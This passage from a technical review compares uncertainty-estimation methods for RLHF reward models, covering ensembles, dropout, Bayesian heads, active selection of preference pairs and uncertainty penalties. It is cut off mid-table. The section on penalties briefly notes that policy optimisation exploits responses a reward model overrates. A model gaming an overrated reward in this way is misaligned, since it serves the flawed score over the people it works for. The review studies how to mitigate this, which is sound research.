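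As backbones grew larger, the ranking score improved by less and less. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because confident mistakes declined more slowly than confident successes grew. For example, if the win rate rises from 80% to 90% while confident mistakes stay at 5% of all pairs, the share of mistakes made confidently doubles from 25% to 50%.

A fixed β could produce the same pattern. The smaller models' probabilities cluster around 0.5, so their margins are small. If margins grow faster with model size than the uncertainty estimates do, more pairs will pass the overlap test at the same β. The larger models' estimates could then be in the right order and need only a larger β. The smaller models were also slightly overconfident when their probabilities were far from 0.5.

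Calibration differed less between methods. On RewardBench, the ECE was typically below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04. However, the EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which also had a poor ranking score. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause. The project page for *RewardUQ* gives 0.04 as an upper limit for every configuration. That is four times the limit of 0.01 that the settings had to meet on UltraFeedback.

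A larger value of λ, which controls how strongly each head is pulled towards its starting weights, might have prevented the failure at 32 billion parameters. The best λ rose from 0 on the two smallest Qwen 3 models to 1 on the two largest, and the search included no value above 1. The loss divides λ by the number of weights in the head, so the same λ pulls each weight less strongly when the embedding is longer. However, a single bad training run could also explain the failure.

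### What was not equal

All four methods had the same training pairs, but other conditions differed.

| Method | Backbones | Members or samples | β | Settings searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 10, up to 32B | 20 | 2 | 27 |
| LoRA adapters | 6, up to 4B | 8 | Not reported | 9 |
| Dropout with DPO | 6, up to 4B | 20 | 2 | 27 |
| Bayesian linear head | 10, up to 32B | None needed | 0.5 | 9 |

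The paper does not explain how the team chose β, so the Bayesian head may lead partly because the chosen value happens to work well for the ranking score.

Keeping β the same for all three training sets also affects the methods differently. The Bayesian head's Hessian adds a term for every pair, so going from 62,000 pairs to 273,000 roughly halves its uncertainty estimates wherever the data outweigh the prior. The small heads' loss averages over the pairs, so although more data gives them more training steps, nothing in the loss makes their spread shrink as the dataset grows. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, so the Bayesian head behaves more sensibly here. But its predictions also become confident more often, which changes its ranking score even if the order of its estimates is no better.

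If rewards are normally distributed, the eight adapters will underestimate the true spread by more than half for about 3 responses in 100, and the 20 small heads will do so for fewer than 1 in 1,000. This can make an uncertain prediction look confident when it is wrong.

The Bayesian head led in most settings, but adapters and dropout were tested only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters. In 12 of the 30 settings (ten backbones, each with three training sets), the Bayesian head was therefore compared only with the small heads. Adapters and dropout might have done well on the larger backbones, particularly the ordinary Qwen 3 models, where frozen embeddings were a weakness.

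The searches may also have been too narrow to show either method at its best. On all six of its backbones, dropout did best with the highest learning rate and the lowest KL coefficient τ in the search. The Bayesian head did best with the highest learning rate on all four Skywork backbones. Better values may lie outside the ranges searched.

The comparisons also test each uncertainty estimate together with a way of training the reward model. Dropout is used with DPO, which trains the whole language model, while the Bayesian head is used with a frozen backbone. When dropout beats the Bayesian head on an ordinary Qwen 3 model, this may be because its rewards are better rather than its uncertainty estimates. Fitting a Bayesian head and an ensemble of small heads to the embeddings of the same fine-tuned model would separate the two effects.

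### One benchmark and possible overlap

RewardBench is the only final test. Most of its labels can be checked, so the results may not apply to votes on matters of taste.

Some of the test pairs may also have been in the backbones' training data. *RewardUQ* reports no check for overlap between RewardBench and the 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork backbones. If a tenth of the test pairs were in that data and the model had memorised them, a true win rate of 85% would be measured as 86.5%. The memorised pairs would probably also have large margins and count as confident successes. Such overlap would exaggerate the advantage of the Skywork backbones, but would distort comparisons between methods on the same backbone much less.

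Overlap between the backbone's training data and the head's would cause a different problem. The Skywork preference dataset and the Skywork backbones come from the same developers, so the backbones may have learned from some of those 77,000 pairs. Their embeddings would then separate preferred from rejected responses more cleanly for those pairs than for new ones. A head trained on them could learn margins that are too large and become overconfident on new pairs.

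### How much chance could explain

The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars, but we can estimate the error from the number of test pairs. For a win rate w on n independent pairs, the standard error is:

√( w(1 − w) / n )

With w = 0.8 and RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 1.4 points on either side. Giving the four categories equal weight widens the range to about 1.6 points on either side, because the smallest category has only a few hundred pairs.

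Two methods can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same pairs, because they share most of the easy and hard cases. The comparison depends on the number of pairs that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If the methods differ on 10% of the pairs, a gap of about 1.1 points would be significant at the 5% level, which is about 34 more correct pairs when all pairs are weighted equally. Publishing the results for each pair would let readers run this test themselves.

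The ranking score is less precise because it also depends on the small number of confident mistakes. For the earlier example of a moderately confident model with a score of 0.46, the 95% range is about ±0.03. On the 1,000 validation pairs used for tuning, the range is about ±0.05, so a search over 27 settings will tend to select one whose score is partly due to chance.

These ranges reflect only variation from the choice of test pairs. Retraining the same method with another seed would add more, and this added variation could be larger for unfamiliar responses than for familiar ones. The frozen-backbone methods would be easy to repeat, since only the heads need retraining. Repeated seeds matter least for the Bayesian head. Its loss has a single minimum, so all runs should reach nearly the same weights if they train for long enough.

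Winning in many settings is also weaker evidence than winning on many separate test sets, because all 30 settings share the same test pairs. If those pairs happen to favour linear heads, they will do so in every setting.

### Scoring each method on the half it trusts most

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares more methods, but its reward models predict numerical ratings instead of preferences. These ratings are helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall score in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. All methods started from the same Llama 3 model, which was already a reward model. For each method, the study ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty and measured prediction error on the least uncertain half.

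The table shows some of the HelpSteer results. The last column is the variance of the ratings in the selected half, which can be calculated from the other two columns because R² equals 1 minus the squared error divided by that variance.

| Method | R² | Mean squared error | Variance of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.95 |
| MC dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.69 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.72 |
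| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.432 | 0.73 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.462 | 0.476 | 0.88 |
| TorchNaut | 0.527 | 0.499 | 1.05 |
| CLEAR | 0.521 | 0.396 | 0.83 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.85 |

A packed ensemble fits several small networks into one. TorchNaut learns the distribution of ratings without assuming its shape, and CLEAR calibrates estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together.

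MC dropout ranks last of the 13 uncertainty methods on R² but sixth on squared error, while TorchNaut ties for second on R² but ranks tenth on squared error. Each method selected its own half of the responses, and the ratings in TorchNaut's half varied about 50% more than those in MC dropout's. TorchNaut's predictions could therefore have larger errors and still explain a larger share of the variation.

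When two methods select different responses, the one with the lower mean squared error can also have the lower R². For example, one method might select four responses with ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3 and predict 2.5 for all of them. Its mean squared error is 0.25, but its R² is zero because the predictions don't separate better responses from worse ones. Another method might select responses with ratings of 0, 1, 3 and 4 and predict 1, 1, 3 and 3. Its mean squared error is 0.5, but its R² is 0.8.

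For choosing between responses, the second method is clearly more useful. Squared error matters more when a system needs the rating itself, for example to check whether a response passes a fixed safety threshold. But a low squared error may again mean only that a method selected responses with typical ratings. On UltraFeedback, conformalised quantile regression reduced the squared error from 1.48 for a random half of the responses to 0.41 for the half it selected, while R² rose only from 0.563 to 0.623. The variance of the ratings in the selected half was about a third of that in a random half.

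The reward predictions also differ between methods. A deep ensemble averages several networks, which usually improves predictions even if its uncertainty estimates are useless. The results do not include each method's error on the full test set, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better predictions rather than better selection. Using the same reward model's predictions for every method, and varying only the uncertainty estimates, would isolate the effect of selection.

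UARM, the study's own method, has the best result on all three measures and all three datasets, so its lead does not depend on the choice between R² and squared error. Some of its leads are small, such as 0.543 against 0.527 for the best alternatives on HelpSteer, and the table has no error bars. Three of the paper's listed baselines are missing from the results. One of them, VBLL, applies Bayesian inference to the final layer and would have been the closest counterpart to the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*.

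### Comparisons in robot control

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences have compared uncertainty methods for longer. Their reward models score each state of the robot, and they apply the Bradley-Terry model to the total rewards of two short recordings. The simulator has a true reward function, which they can use to generate preference labels and measure how well the final policy performs.

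Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensembles of seven networks against dropout with 30 samples. They trained policies by offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

Only 5 of the 17 standard tasks met the threshold for needing informative rewards. In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, the policy scored 4,096 with the true rewards and 3,984 when every reward was replaced by the same constant, while a random policy scored −286. When all rewards are zero, the learning algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), imitates the recorded behaviour it is trained on, which is enough if that behaviour is competent. On the other 12 tasks, a good policy is therefore little evidence that the reward model is good, and even less that its uncertainty estimates are.

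With AWR, ensembles usually led to better policies than dropout on those five tasks. Shin and colleagues report that dropout did better than ensembles when they replaced AWR with conservative Q-learning (CQL), another offline algorithm. The table shows scores for three tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true rewards scores 100. The methods chose pairs either by disagreement between predicted labels or by expected information gain.

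| Task and algorithm | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, AWR | 93.5 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 61.3 |
| Small maze, CQL | 54.8 | 102.3 | 100.4 | 95.2 |
| Medium maze, AWR | 86.4 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| Medium maze, CQL | 33.1 | 1.6 | 115.4 | 34.5 |
| Hopper, AWR | 77.5 | 87.6 | 72.8 | 90.6 |
| Hopper, CQL | 28.7 | 35.9 | 17.5 | 42.0 |

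In these tasks, the order reverses only in the small maze with the disagreement rule. Throughout, the ensemble leads in the medium maze and dropout leads on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. Each figure averages only three runs, and the differences are large enough that a single unusual run could decide several of these comparisons.

The reward models' accuracy was much more stable. In the medium maze, after ten rounds of labelling with the disagreement rule, the ensemble was right on 78.3% of held-out pairs and dropout on 79.5%, but the policies trained from them with AWR scored 86.4 and 52.6, respectively. The policy scores therefore depended heavily on something other than average accuracy, perhaps errors in the few parts of the maze that matter most for reaching the goal, or luck.

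*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) has a stronger design, with 12 tasks and 12 seeds per task. It introduces PreferenceEKF, which restricts a small reward network to 200 directions in weight space and updates a normal distribution over those directions after each label. The study compares PreferenceEKF with an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation for the whole network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling for the final layer. Each method received 68 labels from a simulated annotator that made some mistakes.

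On a normalised measure of fit to test preferences throughout labelling, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, the Laplace approximation by 0.21 and dropout by 0.25. It beat final-layer sampling by only 0.01, which could be due to chance (p = 0.064), but it was much faster, taking about 12 minutes compared with 780.

The ensemble had five members in this comparison, while the other methods used 100 samples. PreferenceEKF still did best when every method was limited to five. In a separate scaling test with three seeds, the gap depended strongly on the number:

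| Final log-likelihood | 5 members or samples | 100 members or samples |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Ensemble | −0.52 | −0.31 |
| Dropout | −0.77 | −0.72 |

Higher values are better. With 100 members, the ensemble nearly caught up, although training that many networks takes much more computation. If the figures are average natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that had learned nothing and gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69, slightly better than dropout. A better-tuned dropout model might have been more competitive, since the study used only one dropout rate, 0.3.

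Which methods did best also depended on the computing budget. PreferenceEKF learns from each new label once, while the other methods retrain on all the labels so far. The ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn the preferences when the study limited them to the same amount of computation as PreferenceEKF. That limit is fair for a system with little time between labels, but unfair to those methods if labels are the main expense.

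The evidence on calibration is more limited, covering one task and three seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), and the ensemble had the best Brier score when it selected its own pairs.

Although the reward models differed in fit, all the methods led to policies of similar quality, equal to or slightly below those trained on the true rewards. Some of the tasks may not have been sensitive enough to reveal a difference, given what Shin and colleagues found with constant rewards. However, policies trained with zero rewards in the study were worse than those trained on the true rewards in most tasks. It is also possible that all the reward models were good enough for policy training that further improvements had no effect.

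### Patterns across the studies

The two studies that introduced new uncertainty methods, UARM and PreferenceEKF, each found their own method to be the best or tied for the best. The two that compared only existing methods, *RewardUQ* and a study by Shin and colleagues, found no consistent winner. Researchers know how to tune their own method and which tests suit it, so the results for UARM and PreferenceEKF need confirmation from other groups.

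Ensembles did better than dropout in most comparisons that gave both the same kind of network. The deep ensemble had a higher R² than dropout on all three rating datasets, and the ensemble fit robot preferences much better in the PreferenceEKF study. When Shin and colleagues had six people label maze recordings, the ensemble led to a better policy than dropout for every participant, whichever rule chose the pairs. Exceptions include Hopper and the squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF. Dropout also did better than the small heads on ordinary Qwen 3 models, but this is not a clear exception because only dropout had a fine-tuned backbone.

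Bayesian methods that cover only a small part of the model were competitive in two different settings. The linear head did well on language-model embeddings, while PreferenceEKF and final-layer sampling did well on small control networks. Applying the Laplace approximation to the whole control network worked much worse. A plausible reason is that an approximation can be accurate for a few hundred well-chosen directions but not for thousands of interacting weights.

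Only *RewardUQ* provides evidence that the starting backbone matters. The study of rating predictors used the same backbone for every method, and the main robot experiments trained small networks from scratch.

Results with human preferences are the least encouraging. When the PreferenceEKF study replaced its simulated annotator with labels from many people, none of the five methods predicted the test preferences well. The paper suggests that the annotators wanted different things, which a single reward function cannot represent. The ranking of the methods under a simulated annotator may therefore not hold for the mixed human judgements that most language-model reward models learn from.

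## Choosing which preference pairs to label

For someone collecting preference data, a good uncertainty estimate matters only if it leads to better choices about what to label. Active learning makes these choices in a loop:

1. A reward model scores candidate responses and estimates its uncertainty about each one.
2. An acquisition rule chooses pairs.
3. People, or a model standing in for them, label those pairs.
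4. Developers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and the loop starts again.

In some studies, the selection rule chooses among existing pairs, so it also determines which prompts enter the data. In others, a language model writes many responses to each prompt, and the rule only selects two of them. In both cases, the rule is separate from the uncertainty estimates, so two rules can use the same estimates to choose different pairs.

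### One prompt and three responses

Suppose an ensemble scores three responses to the same prompt, and β is 1.

| Response | Reward | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Random choice ignores all these numbers and selects each of the three pairs a third of the time.

Another rule picks the pair with the greatest uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) uses a version called InfoMax, which computes bounds on each pair's preference probability from the separate reward intervals and picks the pair whose bounds are furthest apart.

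| Pair | Probability | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.924 | 0.547 |
| A over C | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.262 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 0.378 | 0.989 | 0.611 |

InfoMax selects B and C, even though the model already gives B a fairly high probability of being preferred to C. A rule that selects the pair with the probability closest to 0.5 would select A and B.

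Double Thompson sampling searches for the best response. It draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again until a different response comes out on top. C's upper bound is below A's lower bound, so C can never win, and the rule usually compares A with B. (If no other response wins within a set number of attempts, it picks the second one at random.)

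The remaining rules favor the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper bound on its preference probability, which is A over C at 0.993. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random value for each response and takes the response with the highest, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. If the draws are uniform between the bounds, it picks A and C about 92% of the time.

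So a single set of estimates can lead to any of the three pairs being selected. The selection also depends on the scale of the estimates. If β were 0.2, the widths for A over B and B over C would be 0.118 and 0.107, and InfoMax would select A and B instead.

### A null result in 2022

Gleave and Irving were the first to try active learning with fine-tuned language models as reward models. Their pool was the same set of human comparisons between Reddit summaries as in their oracle test, with the labels hidden until a rule asked for them. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and the rule chose one. They tested random choice against three rules:

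- the comparison whose probability was closest to 0.5;
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen ensemble member;
- the comparison on which the members' probabilities had the greatest variance.

After 4,096 labels and five training runs with different seeds, none of the three selection methods gave significantly higher accuracy than choosing pairs at random. The same was true after 1,024 labels, and on summaries of news articles.

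They considered three explanations: the uncertainty estimates were poor, the rules used them badly, or the comparisons were all about equally informative. They mainly blamed the estimates, because in their oracle test the ensemble's variance correlated only weakly with its errors. They also noted that the variance rule had worked in earlier research on simulated robots and Atari games.

The weak correlation may not be the whole explanation. If the two quantities are related roughly as in a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation between 0.25 and 0.36 means that the comparison with the highest variance out of 16 would have an error around the 63rd to 68th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for random choice. The rule should therefore have selected comparisons with somewhat larger errors than random choice did. But a large error doesn't guarantee a useful label, because the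 label may be noisy, or the comparison may have so little in common with others that learning from it improves few other predictions.

### Two positive results in 2024

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same human comparisons with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. Choosing the comparisons expected to reveal the most about the model's parameters was again no better than random choice on the Reddit data, but it was better on news summaries, which were not in the training pool.

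They attribute the Reddit result to redundancy. The program chose 320 comparisons at a time and updated the uncertainty estimates only after the whole batch was labeled. Two nearly identical comparisons would therefore both look valuable, even though labeling one would remove most of the reason to label the other. The pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and about 30% of the comparisons in a typical batch repeated a prompt.

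BAL-PM adds a second term to the selection rule to favour prompts from parts of the embedding space with few labels so far. It reached the same test likelihood as random choice with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on the news summaries. The reduction on the Reddit data was about the same with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

This study also has the most direct evidence that epistemic uncertainty helps. BAL-PM did worse without its uncertainty term, so the gain did not come from varied prompts alone. It also did much worse when the term measured total uncertainty, which includes disagreement among labellers.

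Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the 2022 result. Gleave and Irving's program drew a fresh random set of 16 comparisons for every choice, which already spread the labels over many prompts. Some estimators can also avoid redundancy without a separate diversity term. For example, the unweighted Bayesian linear head can update its uncertainty estimates without labels, so it could update them after each choice within a batch.

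In the other positive study (*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had the rule choose from 100 new responses that Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote to each prompt. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels in place of people. They measured success by how often this simulated rater preferred the result of best-of-100 sampling to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

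Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs with about a tenth as many labels. The greatest-uncertainty rule did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it keeps selecting pairs that give information about clearly poor responses, which does not help find the best one.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested rules that use a single reward model without uncertainty estimates. The best of these favoured responses with high rewards, and it too fell well short of double Thompson sampling. The single model and the ensemble of ten heads predicted individual labels about equally well, so the quality of those predictions probably does not explain the difference. The ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly, which requires estimating how one label should change the prediction for another.

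The three studies differ in so many ways that their results do not really conflict.

| | Gleave and Irving | Melo and colleagues | Dwaracherla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 16 existing pairs per choice | Whole pool of existing pairs | 100 new responses per prompt |
| Labels | Human | Human | Simulated |
| Reward models | Fully fine-tuned | Small networks, frozen backbone | Small heads, frozen backbone |
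| Measure | Accuracy | Likelihood of test labels | Win rate of the best of 100 |

The number of candidates is probably the most important difference. A hundred responses form 4,950 possible pairs for every prompt, while a fixed pool contains only the pairs already collected. Gleave and Irving warned that a fixed pool could understate the benefit. The measure also matters, because best-of-100 sampling depends on how the reward model ranks the best responses, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on those responses. Accuracy on ordinary pairs would show much less of its benefit.

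### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues compared more rules than any of these studies. They used the same uncertainty estimator for every rule, the ensemble of 20 small heads from *RewardUQ* on a frozen 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters wrote one response each. Each rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen 3 model scored both for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average score was labeled as preferred. The heads could be retrained after every 64 prompts.

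They then used each finished dataset to train a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and separately to tune a language model with DPO. They tested the tuned model on four tests, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The table shows the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's average scores (from 1 to 5) for the chosen and rejected responses.

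| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst by judge | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen 3 over small Qwen 3 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

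Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and below 0.008 after DPO as noise. InfoMax's lead of 0.019 over random choice on RewardBench 2 is therefore within the noise, but its loss of 0.030 after DPO is well above the threshold. InfoMax also did worse than random choice after DPO with each of three other sets of prompts. On RewardBench 2, it beat random choice with two of those sets and trailed it by 0.054 with the third.

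The scores of the selected responses suggest why. InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, older models, and the quality of those responses is hard to predict. A reward model can still learn something about what people value from a label on two mediocre responses. But DPO trains the language model to write more like the chosen response, and InfoMax's chosen responses were worse than the average response in the random dataset. Double Thompson sampling, by contrast, usually picked two excellent responses, so its labels carried little information about what makes a response bad.

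DRTS and DeltaUCB avoid both problems by pairing a strong response with a weak one. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than DPO on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. This advantage depends on having weak responses to choose from. When only the 15 largest models wrote responses, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017.

The advantage over random choice also depends on the tuning method. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, random choice gained 0.123, DeltaUCB 0.126 and DRTS 0.158. With SimPO, another alternative, the gains were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.181. DeltaUCB's lead nearly disappeared with both methods. DRTS kept a clear lead with IPO, but its lead with SimPO was only about one standard deviation of the results from repeated training runs.

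### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

DRTS and DeltaUCB both use uncertainty estimates, but the reward gaps between the responses they pair may contribute more to their success. In the example with three responses, pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest would also select A and C. DeltaUCB would choose differently only if B's uncertainty were above 1.5, which would raise B's upper bound above A's.

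Setting β to zero turns both rules into this simple pairing, so β = 0 would be the ideal control. The appendix to *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a search over β for every rule, but only over the values 1 and 2. The paper has no version of either rule without uncertainty.

The closest substitute is the row that pairs the best and worst of all 30 responses, as scored by the judge. This rule uses no uncertainty estimate, and its results are close to those of DRTS and DeltaUCB. It needs 30 judgements per prompt instead of two, so the learned rewards do save labelling work. But this saving could come entirely from the mean rewards, especially as the Skywork backbone had already learned from millions of preference pairs. Always preferring the large Qwen 3 model's response to the small one's needs no judgements and led to the best result after DPO, but it scored poorly on RewardBench 2, which shows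 that a gap in quality is not enough to train a good reward model.

Repeated runs weaken the case further. When Melikidze and colleagues ran the selection with five seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 on average after DPO and DeltaUCB gained 0.101. Both gains are more than twice that from random choice, but neither method is clearly better than choosing the judge's best and worst responses. On RewardBench 2, the two methods averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random choice. The paper's main results use settings tuned separately for each kind of test, which may explain part of their difference from the repeated runs if those used a single setting.

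### When the most uncertain pair is a good choice

Labeling the most uncertain pairs has worked well in at least one recent study. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses from the current policy and chose the pair whose preference probability varied most across 100 heads. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000.

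Much of this gain came from the frequent updates, since a version that labelled random pairs also did far better than the usual procedure. Choosing the uncertain pairs improved the results further.

Three differences from *ActiveUltraFeedback* could explain why the rule worked here:

- **The candidates.** All 16 responses came from the current policy, so the rule could not fill the dataset with the output of weak models.
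- **The training pairs.** The policy learned from the labelled pair and also from pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the labelled pairs were the only training data for DPO.
- **The uncertainty.** Asghari and colleagues calculated the variance of the preference probability directly, which avoids the overly wide bounds that InfoMax gets from separate reward intervals.

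*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection when a policy learns by DPO from its own fresh responses. The study tested only one strategy, which selected prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by reward margin. Neither quantity separates epistemic uncertainty from label noise, so this result is weak evidence about selection rules that do.

Selection can also make the labels less reliable. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that an LLM judge's errors may balance out over ordinary data but not over the pairs that a selection rule picks. For example, a judge might overrate long answers to programming questions and underrate them elsewhere. If the rule mostly picks programming questions, the reward model will learn to prefer long answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points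 out a different problem with human labelers, who may find the most informative comparisons hard to answer.

### Comparing estimators instead of rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback* varies the rule for selecting pairs but keeps the uncertainty estimator fixed, so it can show which rule suits that ensemble. A benchmark of uncertainty estimates has to vary the estimator and keep the rule, candidates, labeller and number of labels the same. Melikidze and colleagues leave this comparison to future work, although their software allows other estimators.

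*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses the same rule, expected information gain, to choose preference pairs for every method it compares, but it covers only robot control.

Testing a single selection rule is not enough, because the best estimator may depend on the rule. In one of Shin and colleagues' mazes, for example, dropout beat the ensemble easily under the disagreement rule but lost slightly under information gain, though over only three runs. New rules also keep appearing. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that classical experimental design criteria do not suit preference data, and they report needing fewer labels with two rules designed for such data.

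As with the ranking score, each estimator needs its own β, tuned with equal effort, because changing β alone made InfoMax select a different pair in the example.

If an estimator does no better than random choice, either the estimator or the rule could be the problem. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates would help tell which. This keeps the rewards and the overall amount of uncertainty the same but removes information about which responses are uncertain. If a rule does equally well with shuffled estimates, its success comes from something else, such as large gaps in reward.

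The problem can also be the pool. Gleave and Irving suggest estimating the best possible result by repeatedly adding whichever labelled comparison most improves accuracy on held-out data. This requires a fully labelled pool and a lot of computation. If even this procedure barely beats random choice, the pool cannot reveal differences between estimators.

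## Penalising or checking uncertain rewards

Once the preference data are fixed, uncertainty estimates can also influence the policy directly. One method lowers uncertain rewards before the policy learns from them. Another sends uncertain cases to a slower but more accurate judge.

### Three rules for combining an ensemble

An ensemble gives several rewards for each response, but best-of-n sampling and PPO need just one. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine them: the mean of the members' rewards, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times their variance, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose three members give response A rewards of 5, 4 and 0, and response B rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The mean ranks A higher (3 against 2), but the minimum ranks B higher (1 against 0), as does the variance penalty if λ is large enough.

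| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The mean favours A because the two high rewards outweigh the low one, so it offers little protection when a member badly overrates a response. The minimum protects against overrating as long as one member gets the response right, but it also gives a good response a low score if a single member underrates it. The variance rule is a compromise that requires choosing a value for λ.

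The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards affects these rules differently. If one member's constant for a prompt is 10 points below the others', that member will probably supply the minimum for every response, and the ensemble will act like a single reward model. The variance rule is less affected, because an error in the constant that is independent of the other errors adds the same amount to the variance of every response to the prompt, which leaves their order unchanged. With a penalty based on the standard deviation, a shared error can change the order, as it did for two responses in the earlier example.

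### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. They treat a response's reward as a random draw from a distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each member's reward equal weight. An imaginary adversary can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays τ times the KL divergence of Q from p. The penalised reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

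r̃ = min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + τ·KL(Q‖p) )

The adversary's best choice is to multiply p by exp(−r/τ) and divide by Z = E_p[exp(−r/τ)], so that the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is then −E_Q[r]/τ − log Z. Multiplying this by τ and adding E_Q[r] cancels the average reward, which leaves:

r̃ = −τ·log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

When τ is very large, any departure from p costs too much, and r̃ approaches the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest reward, and r̃ approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into a series:

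r̃ = μ − σ²/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, all terms after the second are zero, so the penalty is exactly σ²/(2τ), the variance rule with λ = 1/(2τ).

The approximation fails for the earlier ensemble of ten, which has eight rewards of 3 and two of −2. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 4 (dividing by the number of members).

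| τ | Exact formula | Mean minus σ²/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

At τ = 0.1, the approximation gives −18, although no member's reward is below −2. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few members are not enough to estimate the later terms. The exact formula tends to penalise too little in small ensembles, because the members' rewards can easily all be above the worst plausible reward.

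They also propose using the policy's own KL coefficient as the adversary's τ, so that λ needs no tuning. That looks unrealistic at typical settings. Coste and colleagues' best PPO runs with the variance rule had a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would imply λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal, and report no experiments. The formula relates the rules to each other, but developers still have to tune the penalty's strength.

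Probability theory alone doesn't require a penalty for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to derive the same expression with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward. The reason to penalise uncertainty is that optimisation favours responses the reward model overrates.

### Doubling the estimate can reverse a choice

With τ = 0.5, the normal-distribution penalty is simply σ². The table shows the effect of doubling both uncertainty estimates.

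| | Reward | σ | Penalised reward | Doubled σ | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
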